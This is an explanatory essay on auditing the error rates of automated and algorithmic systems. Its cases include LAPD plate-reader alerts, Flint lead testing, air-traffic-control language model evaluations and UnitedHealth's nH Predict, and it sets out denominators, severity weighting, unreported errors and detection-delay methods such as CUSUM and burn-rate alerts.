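Police in Los Angeles use cameras that read licence plates and compare them with "hot lists" of stolen cars and other vehicles of interest. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) examined alerts from August and September 2025. It counted 161 alerts where the camera had matched the plate correctly but the car was not stolen, and 337 that led to the recovery of a stolen car.

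The audit gives no error rate. Straight Arrow's *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* reports a 32.3% error rate for Flock Safety's cameras, which equals 161 divided by the sum of 161 and 337. But the alerts in the audit came from in-car cameras made by a different company, Axon, and officers had confirmed that the plate matched in all 161 cases. Biometric Update's *LAPD's withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight* more accurately connects the 161 alerts with outdated hot lists.

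The audit contains at least four numbers that somebody could put under the 161:

| Denominator | Wrong alerts as a share of it | The question it comes closest to answering |
|---|---|---|
| 210,568,103 plates read | 0.00008% | How likely is a passing car to set off a wrong alert? |
| 50,183 alerts | 0.3% | How often does an alert on an officer's screen concern a car that is not stolen? |
| 5,911 different plates | 2.7% | How many of the flagged cars were not stolen? |
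| 498 alerts that ended in "not stolen" or a recovery | 32.3% | When officers looked into an alert and recorded what they found, how often was the car not stolen? |

The highest rate is over 400,000 times the lowest. A police department that wanted to look good could quote the top row, and a campaigner could quote the bottom one. Both figures would be arithmetically correct.

Each row has a flaw. The count of plates read covers the department's cameras generally, while the 161 comes only from in-car alerts, so the numerator and denominator cover different equipment. The 50,183 alerts include many duplicates, because several police cars at one scene each receive an alert for the same plate. The auditors removed duplicates before sorting the outcomes, so dividing 161 by the raw total makes the rate too low. Counting plates instead of alerts avoids the duplication, but the outcome categories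 add up to more than 5,911, and the auditors do not consider the data a complete or accurate measure.

The last row, with 498 alerts, comes closest to what a driver or a police commissioner would want to know, but it probably leaves out some correct alerts. Officers could select only one outcome per alert, so a stop that ended in an arrest may appear under arrests and not under recoveries, even if the police got the car back. There were 68 stops that ended in an arrest, mostly for taking or stealing a vehicle. If none of them are among the 337 recoveries, adding them lowers the rate to 28%.

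Some wrong alerts are probably missing as well. For 4,575 alerts, the recorded outcome was "no action taken", which the software also enters when an officer selects nothing. An officer who checked the records, saw that the car was no longer stolen and drove on might well have selected nothing. The roof-mounted cameras on about 140 police cars recorded no outcomes at all. The true share could be higher or lower than 32.3%. Checking whether each car in a random sample of the "no action" alerts was stolen at the time would help show which.

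Straight Arrow also links the wrong alerts to high-risk stops, in which officers draw their weapons and order people out of the car. The audit counts 46 high-risk stops, but they are among the 68 stops that ended in arrests. It does not establish how many of the 161 alerts led to any stop. To calculate the rate of wrongful stops, an auditor would need to know how many cars officers stopped because of an alert. The department had no reliable record of that, and the Inspector General recommended that it start keeping one.

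### How bad a subgroup can get

An operator can count the right errors, divide them by the right cases and still miss a serious fault, because an overall rate is an average. Suppose a group makes up a share *w* of all cases and has an error rate *g*, while everyone else has an error rate *r*. The overall rate is then

overall rate = *w* × *g* + (1 − *w*) × *r*

If *T* is the declared threshold, the highest rate the group can reach without causing a breach is

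*g* = (*T* − (1 − *w*) × *r*) / *w*

At its 2% limit, the benefits agency can make 200 errors a week before it is in breach. The 9,000 claimants who are not self-employed, with their error rate of 1%, account for 90 of them, which leaves room for 110 among the 1,000 who are, a rate of 11%. Smaller groups can do much worse:

| Group's share of all claims | Highest error rate without a breach |
|---|---|
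| 50% | 3% |
| 20% | 6% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 2% | 51% |
| 1% | 100% |

For a group of 1%, the formula gives 101%, so there is no limit. The agency could wrongly decide all 100 of that group's weekly claims and still report an overall rate of 1.99%.

The agency's actual fault, a 21% error rate on claims from self-employed people, causes a breach only because they make 10% of all claims. If they made 5%, the overall rate would be exactly 2.0%, which does not exceed the threshold, and the fault could continue indefinitely without breaching it.

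Under the formula, the error rate allowed for one group also rises when the rate for everyone else falls. If the agency halves the error rate for other claimants to 0.5%, the rate for self-employed claimants can rise from 11% to 15.5% without breaching the threshold. Adding error-free cases has the same effect. If the agency counts its 10,000 renewals, it can make 400 errors a week. Other claimants still account for only 90 of these, so 310 of the 1,000 self-employed claims can be wrong, nearly three times the original 110.

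An auditor who knows the threshold and the normal rate can use the formula, before seeing any subgroup data, to calculate how large a group could fail completely without anyone noticing. For the agency, that is about 101 claims a week. The auditor can then look for groups of around that size that the system treats differently, for instance because their claims come through another form or need data from another source. Someone has to decide in advance which groups to follow, because following a great many also produces false alarms by chance.

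Subgroup error rates can be hard to interpret. Eight of London's ten false alerts involved people from Black ethnic backgrounds. The Metropolitan Police said in the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* that the figure was "based on a very small sample size" and that the imbalances were not statistically significant.

With only ten false alerts, whether chance could easily explain eight of them involving Black people depends on what share of the three million faces belonged to Black people. If the share was half and the system was equally likely to misidentify anyone, eight or more of the ten would involve Black people about once in 18 tries, which most statisticians would not call significant. If the share was a fifth, the same assumption would produce that result about once in 13,000 tries, and chance would be a poor explanation. The false-alert rate per face would then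 be 16 times as high for Black people as for everyone else.

The missing number is again a denominator, in this case the ethnic mix of the crowd. The police permanently delete the biometrics of people who are not on the watchlist, so they would presumably have to estimate that mix. London's population as a whole is a bad guide because the police concentrate the cameras in areas with more crime. If there is a real imbalance, the make-up of the watchlist could contribute to it as well as the software. Tests by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, are better evidence because testers can know how many people of each group they put in front of the camera. The force says these tests found the system balanced by ethnicity and gender at the settings it uses. The system could still do worse on the street than in a controlled test, and the force says it will keep the matter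 under review.

### Flint and the worst tenth

Some regulators use a percentile instead of an average. Flint, Michigan, which became known nationally in the mid-2010s for lead in its drinking water, still tests for lead every six months. Regulators compare the 90th percentile, the level that 90% of the samples do not exceed, with a limit called the action level. The limit was 15 parts per billion (ppb) until 2025, and Michigan has since lowered its own to 12. This rule works much like a declared threshold of 10%, with each sample above the action level counted as an error.

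The worst tenth of the samples has no effect on the result, however bad those samples are. In a round of 60 samples, six homes could have 16 ppb or 1,600 ppb and the 90th percentile would be the same. The tests are supposed to show whether the chemicals that the city adds to the water stop pipes from corroding, and for that purpose it makes sense that a single bad tap cannot decide the outcome. A family that wants to know whether its own water is safe learns very little from the figure. (How much worse 1,600 ppb is than 16 is a matter of severity, which any count of errors leaves out.)

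A percentile is also sensitive to removing a few samples. Suppose seven of 60 samples are above the action level. The 90th percentile is the 54th reading from the bottom, which is one of those seven, so the city is over the limit. If officials then discard two of the seven because the buildings did not qualify for testing, five high readings remain among 58, and the city passes. The officials may be right about both buildings, but an auditor should ask for the reading of every discarded sample and check, as with the SNAP reviews, whether the low readings got the same scrutiny.

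Flint's more recent results fell sharply for a different reason. According to *Lead levels in Flint decline in latest round of water testing* (2024), from Michigan's environment department, EGLE, the 90th percentile for lead fell from 10 ppb in the second half of 2023 to 1 ppb in the first half of 2024. EGLE credited the water treatment, but said the drop was also because this round included no non-residential buildings.

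The City of Flint explained the difference to residents in *EGLE: Lead levels in Flint decline in latest round of water testing*. The protective chemicals work best when water flows through the pipes every day, but in many businesses it sits still for long periods. The city had been replacing lead pipes at homes as fast as it found them, so it had few homes with lead pipes left to test and had to use more businesses. In autumn 2023 it dug up about 1,000 more sites, found over 200 homes with lead pipes, and tested many of those homes. The city thought 1 ppb more accurately reflected the water in homes where people use it regularly.

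That is a reasonable claim about homes, but a poor basis for saying that the city's water improved tenfold in six months, because the two percentiles don't show how much of the fall came from the water rather than the choice of buildings. In this round the percentile did not obscure any dramatic results, since only two of the 64 samples were above 3 ppb and the highest was 13. Outsiders could check this because EGLE published those numbers alongside the percentile.

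The 90th percentile has since risen again, from 3 ppb in the first half of 2025 to 6 ppb in the second. EGLE's *Flint water enters 10th year of lead testing compliance* (2026) attributes part of the rise to a larger number of business sites. Of the 61 places tested, 45 were single-family homes and 16, over a quarter, were businesses or multi-family buildings. If those 16 had the highest readings, the 90th percentile would be a reading from one of them, and lead levels in the 45 homes could have risen or fallen without changing it.

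Officials disclosed the change of buildings both when the reported level fell and when it rose, and the city was well below the action level each time. They could have separated changes in the water from changes in the sample by publishing one percentile for homes and another for businesses, or by retesting the same buildings. Retesting gets harder as the city replaces lead pipes, because a home whose pipe has been replaced no longer qualifies for the calculation. Businesses then make up more of the remaining sample, so the replacements themselves can raise the reported level.

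## Checking for harm the metric does not reach

Even when the error definition and the denominator are sound, people can lose far more than the reported rate suggests. An error rate counts a $5 mistake and a $5,000 mistake the same. It includes only errors that somebody has found, which in many systems means errors that somebody complained about. It also stops at a point the operator chose, usually when the system produces its result, so it leaves out any later harm to people, called downstream harm.

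### How large the errors are

Suppose the benefits agency's 100 routine errors a week cost claimants $20 each, or $2,000 in all. The fault adds 200 errors of $600 each, or another $120,000. Errors triple to 300, but the money wrongly withheld rises 61-fold to $122,000.

Managers who want to get the error rate back to 2% will look for the errors that are easiest to fix, which are probably the routine ones that staff have dealt with for years. If the agency eliminates all 100 routine errors but does not fix the fault, 200 errors remain. The rate is then exactly 2.0%, which is not a breach, but claimants still lose $120,000 a week, 60 times the normal amount.

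The agency could prevent this by declaring a second limit, in dollars lost per claim. Its error limit is twice the normal level, and the same rule applied to the normal loss of 20 cents a claim would set the limit at 40 cents. In the faulty week the loss is $12.20 a claim, and fixing the routine errors only reduces it to $12.00.

Financial harms are easy to compare because they are all measured in money. For most other harms, somebody has to decide how much worse one error is than another and give the worse one more weight in the total, which is called severity weighting.

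### Lost callsigns and wrong runways

Air traffic control is a good test of severity weighting, because a controller's instruction mixes trivial details with ones that keep aircraft apart. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 1,000 transcribed radio messages from ground control at Singapore's Changi Airport. The messages contained 4,779 labelled pieces of information, including 270 greetings but only 68 runways. A system that got every runway wrong and everything else right would have an error rate of 1.4%, within the benefits agency's 2% limit.

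No model did quite that, but runways were a weak point. Several models got no more than about a fifth of them right, while the best often got over 94% of callsigns right. When the researchers started from the audio instead of a clean transcript, the share of messages in which the system got the action and every critical detail right fell to zero, to two decimal places. That test used GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model that had scored only 16% on clean transcripts, so a stronger model might do better.

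In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, a larger study from the same university, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) worked out the weights more carefully. They asked 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India to rate, from 0 to 10, how serious it would be to lose or misread each kind of information. Callsigns, altitudes and runways averaged about 8.8, while radio frequencies averaged 3.9. The researchers turned the ratings into weights of 1 for a callsign, altitude or runway, 0.5 for a condition such as "after passing RIVER", and 0.4 for a frequency.

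One test instruction was for an aircraft to climb to a certain altitude. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the altitude but lost the callsign, so nobody could tell which aircraft should climb. Its F1 score, a standard measure that weights every piece of information equally, was still 0.889 out of 1.

Adding up the weights of the pieces the model got right gives 1.5 out of 2.5, or 0.6. Chang and colleagues considered this kind of score too forgiving, because the correct altitude partly makes up for the lost callsign. Their preferred score multiplies the pieces together instead of adding them, which works out as

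score = 0.00001 ^ (lost weight / total weight)

Losing the callsign, which has a weight of 1 out of 2.5, gives a multiplied score of 0.01. In another instruction, a model left out only the word "tower", which has a weight of 0.2. Its F1 score was 0.909, nearly the same as for the lost callsign, but its multiplied score was 0.824.

Controllers also judged 200 of the models' outputs. Their judgments correlated at 0.68 with the multiplied score, 0.59 with the added score and 0.44 with a score that ignores severity. Weighting errors by severity therefore brings the metric closer to expert opinion, but the two still differ.

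The 0.00001 in the formula is arbitrary. If it were 0.001, the lost callsign would score 0.06. Chang and colleagues report that varying this number across four orders of magnitude left their scores unchanged at the precision they used, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. The ranking of the models may well stay the same, but anyone who declared a threshold on this score would have to fix the number in advance.

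Weighting errors by severity also lets an operator game the metric by classing a serious error as minor. Experts disagree enough about severity to make that choice defensible. Half of the 40 controllers rated the risk "high" when a pilot repeats an instruction but leaves out a condition, and 45% chose one of the two grades above that.

An auditor can have independent experts regrade a sample of errors and count how often the operator's grade is lower than theirs. Chang and colleagues ran a similar check on AI models, using 1,000 pilot replies they had constructed. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-Plus had scored almost the same at extracting information from instructions, but GPT-4o-mini rated the risk too low in 46% of the replies, compared with 5% for Qwen-Plus.

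Even a weighted average can hide a rare disaster among thousands of good results. Boston and colleagues instead sort failures into four grades, adapted from an American military safety standard. A failure in the most severe grade halts automated processing, and one in the second requires a person to check the result before anyone relies on it. In their test on synthetic audit documents, the rules sent 243 findings to people and 10,210 to automated tracking. This saves reviewers a great deal of work, but a serious failure graded too low would go to automated tracking.

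### Errors that nobody reports

Suppose the benefits agency counts an error only when a claimant wins an appeal. If one in ten wronged claimants appeals and wins, only 30 of the 300 errors count, and the agency would report an error rate of 0.3% when the true rate is 3%. It would not breach its 2% limit until the true rate exceeded 20%.

The trend in the reported rate is still informative as long as the share of wronged claimants who appeal and win stays the same. The normal error rate of 1% would be reported as 0.1%, and the fault would still triple it. If the agency introduces a longer appeal form and only one wronged claimant in 30 now appeals and wins, the count drops to 10 and the reported rate returns to 0.1%, with the fault still there. Some errors never lead to an appeal, since a claimant whom the agency pays too much has no reason to object.

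### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States, has made one figure based on appeals famous. The case concerns nH Predict, a tool built by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, which estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing them with about six million others. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who fractured his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

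The complaint, filed in November 2023, alleges that about 90% of such denials were overturned when appealed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The widely quoted "90% error rate" is this reversal rate, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

UnitedHealth denies the central claim. The company says that only medical directors make coverage decisions and that staff use the tool to plan care, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). It told reporters again in June 2026 that the algorithm does not dictate how long patients can stay, according to The Spokesman-Review's *UnitedHealth’s $3 billion AI push has bots calling doctors* (2026).

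In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal law overrides them. He let two contract claims proceed, and these depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over documents on how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgment, but not the tool's source code. The order did not decide whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

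The plaintiffs want to represent other patients as a class, and the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until September 14 to submit expert evidence for that. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that the two sides were still arguing in August over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence. The court has not tested the 90% figure in any of these rulings.

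Even if both alleged figures are right, neither is an error rate. Out of 10,000 denials, patients would appeal 20 and win 18. If a successful appeal means the denial was wrong, at least 18 of the 10,000 (0.18%) were wrong. Nobody has checked the other 9,980, so the true share could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. A critic who quotes 90% assumes that the unchecked denials were wrong as often as the appealed ones. If a company quoted 0.18%, it would be assuming that every unchecked denial was correct.

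Federal investigators have better figures on a related decision, whether an insurer will pay for a patient to enter a nursing facility at all. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined June 2024 requests to 19 insurers that run private plans under Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people. The insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those.

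For every 10,000 requests, that means about 1,200 denials, 216 appeals and 205 reversals. The reversals are 95% of appeals, 17% of denials and 2% of requests. Nobody appealed the other 984 denials, so the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 17%, if all of those were correct, to 99%, if none were.

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would mean that fewer than 95% of the 984 denials were wrong. But a patient who has just left hospital may be too ill to appeal, even with a strong case. The HHS Office of Inspector General concludes that insurers initially denied some patients medically necessary care, and it raises concerns about the denials that nobody appealed. It does not claim that 95% of all denials were wrong.

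Health insurers objected to the report (Connole, 2026, *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*). An insurer could fairly argue that a reversal does not prove the first decision unreasonable, because the doctor may have sent better records with the appeal. The patient needed the care either way, so an auditor should decide in advance whether "error" means a decision that was wrong on the evidence the insurer had or one that was wrong for the patient.

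It is also hard to tell how much nH Predict contributed. NaviHealth handled half of the nursing-facility requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. But Becker's reports in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* that naviHealth denied a much larger share of requests for long-term acute care hospitals (73%) and inpatient rehabilitation facilities (68%). UnitedHealth has given the court evidence that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either type of facility, so the high denial rates there must have another cause.

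Reversal rates also vary by type of care, so the rate for one kind of decision is a poor guide to the rate for another. The companion report from the HHS Office of Inspector General, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, found that insurers reversed only 36% of the long-term hospital care denials that patients appealed.

To find the true error rate, somebody has to review denials that nobody appealed. If independent doctors examined a random sample of the 984 and judged 30% of them wrong, that would suggest about 295 more errors on top of the 205 reversals, or about 500 wrong denials out of 1,200 (42%). The same doctors should also review some approvals, because patients don't appeal those.

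### Activity instead of outcomes

Some metrics measure what a system does but not what happens to people. Meta, which owns Facebook, has published a "proactive rate" for hate speech, which is the share of the hate speech it acted on that its own systems found before a user reported it. The company's internal estimates of the share of all hate speech that it removed were much lower.

A platform can have a high proactive rate and still remove very little hate speech. Suppose users post 1,000 hateful messages and the platform removes 50, of which its software found 48 before anyone complained. The proactive rate is 48 out of 50, or 96%, but the platform has removed only 5% of the hate speech. The proactive rate doesn't count the other 950 messages. If users get tired of reporting and the platform misses the two messages it removed because of their reports, the proactive rate rises to 100% although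 more hate speech stays up.

Meta replied that prevalence, the share of all content views that are views of hate speech, is the better measure. A company can estimate it by checking a random sample of views. Prevalence comes much closer to what people experience, because it weights each message by how often it is seen and includes messages the software missed.

Prevalence still has the weaknesses of any average. A prevalence of 0.05% would mean 500,000 views of hate speech in every billion, and most of those views could be by members of the groups under attack. Prevalence would also drop if people watched more cooking videos while the amount of hate speech on the platform stayed the same. And it gives a threat the same weight as an insult.

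The nH Predict case includes another activity measure. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. If that is accurate, the target measured how closely staff followed the algorithm, which would make UnitedHealth's position that the tool is only a guide harder to defend. If the algorithm projected 20 days for a patient who needed 30, staff would meet the target by sending the patient home 10 days early and miss it by providing the care the patient needed.

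### Following cases to their outcome

An auditor can look for harm outside the metric by taking a random sample of cases and following each one past the point where the operator stopped counting. For the benefits agency, the auditor would check whether the decision was right, how much money the claimant lost, when the correct payment arrived and what happened in the meantime. At a 3% error rate, a sample of 200 claims would contain only about six errors, so the auditor should add some confirmed errors and some refusals that nobody appealed, and report each group separately.

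Contacting people is slow, and those whom an error hurt most can be the hardest to find. A claimant who has lost their home may no longer have the address or phone number in the file. If the auditor drops everyone who does not reply, the sample will understate the harm. It helps to report how many people could not be reached and to try some of them again.

Claimants can also fall behind on rent for reasons unrelated to the agency. Comparing claimants who received a wrong decision with similar claimants who received the right one gives a rough idea of how much the errors added.

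The auditor can then list who bears the cost of each kind of error. If the agency counts only successful appeals, the list might begin like this:

| What goes wrong | Who bears the cost | Effect on the error count |
|---|---|---|
| The agency refuses a valid claim, and the claimant wins an appeal three months later | The claimant, and perhaps a landlord waiting for rent | One error |
| The agency refuses a valid claim, and the claimant gives up | The claimant, and any relatives who help out | None |
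| The agency pays too much | Taxpayers, then the claimant if the agency demands the money back | None |
| The agency makes the right decision two months late | The claimant | None |

Such a list often shows that the people harmed by an error are not the ones whose complaints the operator counts. It can also suggest that most of the errors affect one group, which error rates for each group would confirm or rule out.

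Finally, the auditor should describe in one sentence a serious harm that could grow without changing the metric. For the benefits agency, this could be "A claimant wrongly loses $600, does not appeal and falls behind on rent." The auditor can then ask the operator which of its published figures would rise if this happened to ten times as many people. If the operator cannot name one, the threshold does not protect those claimants, and the operator needs a measure that includes them, such as a regular review of refusals that nobody appealed.

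## Checking how long the rule takes to notice a fault

The longer a fault continues, the more people it harms, so an auditor also needs to know the detection delay, which is how long the rule takes to register a breach. Much of that delay follows from the rule's wording, so an auditor can calculate that part before anything goes wrong.

### The delay in a rolling average

The benefits agency calculates its error rate over the last four weeks. After the first faulty week, those four weeks include three normal weeks with 100 errors each and one week with 300. That makes 600 errors in 40,000 claims, or 1.5%. After the second faulty week the rate is exactly 2.0%, which does not exceed the limit. After the third it reaches 2.5%. The agency has made 900 wrong decisions in those three faulty weeks, 600 of them because of the fault.

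The calculation works for any window. Let *W* be the length of the window in weeks, *p0* the normal error rate, *p1* the rate during the fault and *T* the declared threshold. After *k* faulty weeks,

rate = [(*W* − *k*) × *p0* + *k* × *p1*] / *W*

and this exceeds *T* once

*k* > *W* × (*T* − *p0*) / (*p1* − *p0*)

For the agency, the fraction is (2 − 1) / (3 − 1), or one half, so more than half of the window has to be faulty.

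| Window | Faulty weeks before a breach | Wrong decisions in those weeks | Of which the fault caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 3 | 900 | 600 |
| 12 weeks | 7 | 2,100 | 1,400 |
| 52 weeks | 27 | 8,100 | 5,400 |

A fault shorter than the delay never causes a breach. With the 52-week window, a fault that lasts half a year can cause 5,200 extra wrong decisions without the agency ever exceeding its limit.

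A rule with a long window still catches a total failure quickly. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide for engineers who run online services, gives the example of a service that may fail on 0.1% of requests. If the error rate is measured over 36 hours, a complete outage takes the service over that limit in 2 minutes and 10 seconds, which is 0.1% of 36 hours, as the formula predicts. An operator can therefore truthfully advertise a fast response to outages while its rule takes most of a year to detect a small fault. If the agency's fault had raised the error rate to only 2.1%, the rule with the 52-week window would have taken 48 weeks to detect it.

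A low error rate before the fault also delays the breach. If the agency's normal rate were 0.5%, the same fault would take 32 weeks instead of 27 to cause a breach over a 52-week window.

The window is easy to change, too. Suppose that in the third faulty week the agency switches from four weeks to 12, perhaps arguing that the longer average is more stable. Its rate that week is then 1.5% instead of 2.5%, and the breach comes four weeks later. An auditor should recalculate the rate over the old window, as with any other change of definition.

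Some operators calculate the error rate only once a quarter. If a fault starts in the eighth week of a 13-week quarter, that quarter has seven normal weeks and six faulty ones, and its rate is 1.92%, which is below the threshold. The next figure appears 13 weeks later, so the fault runs for 19 weeks before anyone reports a breach. A 13-week average updated every week would have shown the breach after seven weeks.

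### Clauses that restart the count

A rule may also require the rate to stay above the limit for some time, such as four weeks in a row. This is meant to filter out brief spikes, but one week below the limit restarts the count. If the agency's weekly rates repeat the pattern 3%, 3%, 3%, 1.9%, it makes over 14,000 wrong decisions a year and never has to halt.

Google describes a service that fails completely for five minutes out of every ten. Its alert goes off only after a problem has lasted ten minutes without a break, so it never goes off, even though each spike uses up almost 12% of the failures the service is allowed in 30 days. Google advises against requiring a minimum duration, partly because the requirement ignores severity. If the minimum is one hour, the alert for a total outage takes as long as the alert for a failure rate of 0.2%.

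An operator can also produce the good week deliberately. If the agency holds back 530 self-employed claims until the following Monday, the week's rate falls to 1.99%. The next week's rate rises to 3.9%, but that week is only the first of a new count. An auditor should therefore check how many claims the agency decided each week as well as how many it got wrong.

### Outcomes that arrive late

The example so far assumes that the agency knows by the end of each week which decisions were wrong. If it takes eight weeks to find out, the four-week window shows the breach after week 11 instead of week 3, by which time there have been 3,300 wrong decisions.

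The delay gets worse when the operator divides the errors found so far by all its recent decisions. Suppose half of all errors take more than a month to find. A four-week window then never includes more than 150 of the 300 errors from any faulty week, because the rest are found after that week has left the window. The reported rate therefore stays at or below 1.5% however long the fault lasts. To prevent this, the operator can assign each error to the week of the original decision and republish the older figures as more errors are found.

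*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the wait for outcomes the "blind period". In card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers report charges they didn't make, and in medicine it can last years. During this period, many operators monitor the system's input data for changes. Solozobov tested this approach on about 590,000 transactions, introducing artificial changes and hiding the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. The monitoring detected every change that altered the inputs but missed the one that altered only their relationship to fraud.

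The second result could have been predicted without the experiment, since nothing in the inputs had changed for a monitor to find. The agency's system could easily have this kind of fault. If the law on self-employed income changed and nobody updated the system, the claims and the decisions would both look normal.

It is also hard to tell from a visible change in the inputs whether the error rate has risen or fallen, so somebody still has to check actual cases. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) reports on a model of people's incomes with an error rate of 17.1% in California. The inputs in Washington, D.C., and South Dakota differed from California's by comparable amounts, but the error rate was 14.9% in D.C. and 27.8% in South Dakota.

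### Who has to prove what

Checking is expensive, so most operators check only a sample of decisions. Suppose reviewers audit 100 random decisions a week and find, on average, one error when the system is working normally and three during the fault.

With numbers this small, chance strongly affects the results. If the agency halted whenever a single week's audit found more than two errors, it would halt a healthy system about four times a year. It would also miss the fault in about 42% of the weeks it lasted.

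An operator may therefore want proof before it halts anything. A common form of proof is a 95% confidence interval, a range around the observed rate that allows for the luck of the sample. For an observed rate *p* in *n* audited cases, it runs from

*p* − 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*) to *p* + 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

Say the agency must halt only when the lower end exceeds 2%. At an observed rate of 3%, that takes about 1,118 audited cases, or 12 weeks, during which the system makes 3,600 wrong decisions. A demand for 99% confidence raises the figure to about 1,931 cases, or 20 weeks. Halving the audit to 50 decisions a week would stretch the original 12 weeks to 23, so under this rule an operator that checks less may carry on for longer. (All of these figures assume that the sample contains only faulty weeks. Mixing in earlier ones makes the wait longer still.)

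The rule can also be reversed, so that the agency may continue only while the upper end of the interval stays below 2%. At an observed rate of 1%, this takes about 381 audited cases, or four weeks of audits. That is probably too few in practice, because the formula is rough when there are only four errors, and an exact method requires closer to 800 cases.

Under the reverse rule, uncertainty counts against the agency. Once it has four weeks of audits, the first faulty week would on average raise the count from four errors to six, and the agency would have to stop. The first rule let it continue for 12 weeks on audits of the same size. But the reverse rule would also stop an agency whose system has no fault if chance added one error, since five errors in 400 cases put the upper end at 2.3%. This would happen in more than a third of four-week periods. The agency could avoid nearly all of these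 halts by auditing 1,000 decisions a week, and the reverse rule gives it a reason to pay for the larger audits, which would only make it stop sooner under the first rule.

Statistical research on monitoring mostly starts from the assumption that favours the operator, which is that the risk is under control until evidence accumulates against it. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) does this too. It describes the reversed test, which assumes the risk is too high until evidence shows otherwise, only for the simpler situation in which cases keep coming from the same source. The restriction makes sense, because last month's good results are evidence about this month only if nothing has changed. An agency working under the reversed rule would have to keep producing new evidence that the risk is under control.

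### Cumulative sums

Hospitals have a method for noticing small, lasting deteriorations sooner. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up how far each result exceeds a reference value. For the agency, the reference could be 150 errors a week, between the normal 100 and a clearly bad week:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + this week's errors − 150)

The chart gives an alarm when the sum exceeds 50. In a normal week the calculation gives 100 − 150 = −50, so the sum stays at zero. The first faulty week takes it to 150, so the alarm comes after one week and 300 wrong decisions.

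If a weaker fault caused 180 errors a week, the sum would be 30 after one week and 60 after two, which is enough to trigger an alarm. The four-week average would settle at 1.8% and never breach the threshold. An operator could fairly reply that 1.8% is within its declared limit. The alarm shows that something has changed, but whether the change requires a halt depends on the rule.

*Debate*, an article on monitoring surgical performance, explains that the floor at zero allows quick detection of a deterioration even after a run of good results. Without the floor, a normal year would leave the agency's sum at −2,600, and the fault would take 18 weeks to raise it to the alarm level.

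Surgeons' patients differ in how ill they are, so *Debate* also gives a version that adjusts for risk. On a chart designed to detect a doubling in the odds of death, the death of a patient with an estimated 10% risk adds 0.60 to the sum, while the death of one with a 50% risk adds 0.29. This is fairer to surgeons who take difficult cases, but whoever estimates the risks can delay an alarm by overstating them. An auditor should therefore check that the estimates were made before the operation.

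*Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* explains that a higher alarm level lengthens the average time to a false alarm, but also to a true one. For its audits of 100 decisions a week, the agency could set the reference at two errors and the alarm at any sum above four. If errors occur independently, a healthy system would cause a false alarm about once every 36 years, and the chart would detect the fault after a little over five weeks on average. The confidence-interval rule needed 12 weeks with the same audits. Real errors often arrive in clusters, for instance when one bad data file spoils a whole batch, and this makes false alarms more frequent.

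### Paired short and long windows

Engineers at Google combine several windows. They treat the errors that a limit allows as a budget and measure how fast a service uses it up. This speed, called the burn rate, is the current error rate divided by the allowed rate. At a burn rate of 1, the service uses up its budget exactly at the end of the period. The agency's burn rate is normally 0.5 and rises to 1.5 during the fault.

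A severe failure then needs only a short window, and a mild one needs a long window. Google pairs each long window with a shorter one, and an alert requires the burn rate to be above the set level in both. These are its suggested settings for a service that may fail on 0.1% of requests, with the error rate each would require under the agency's 2% limit:

| Long window | Short window | Burn rate above | Error rate at a 2% limit | What happens |
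|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 28.8% | An engineer gets an immediate call |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 12% | An engineer gets an immediate call |
| 24 hours | 2 hours | 3 | 6% | Someone looks at it on the next working day |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 2% | Someone looks at it on the next working day |

The short window is there to end the alert once the errors stop. In one of Google's examples, a service has 15% errors for ten minutes, and the alert starts after five. The short window ends it five minutes after the errors stop, whereas the long window alone would have kept it going for an hour. Staff who see alerts about problems that are already over may learn to ignore alerts.

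Only the last pair would detect the agency's 3% fault. By the delay formula, detection would take a day and a half, with about 65 wrong decisions in that time, if the system runs day and night and someone learns of each error immediately. Neither condition holds if reviewers check claims by hand.

Copying the settings can also produce an alert that never goes off. If a limit allows 10% errors, even a total failure has a burn rate of only 10, but the first pair needs 14.4.

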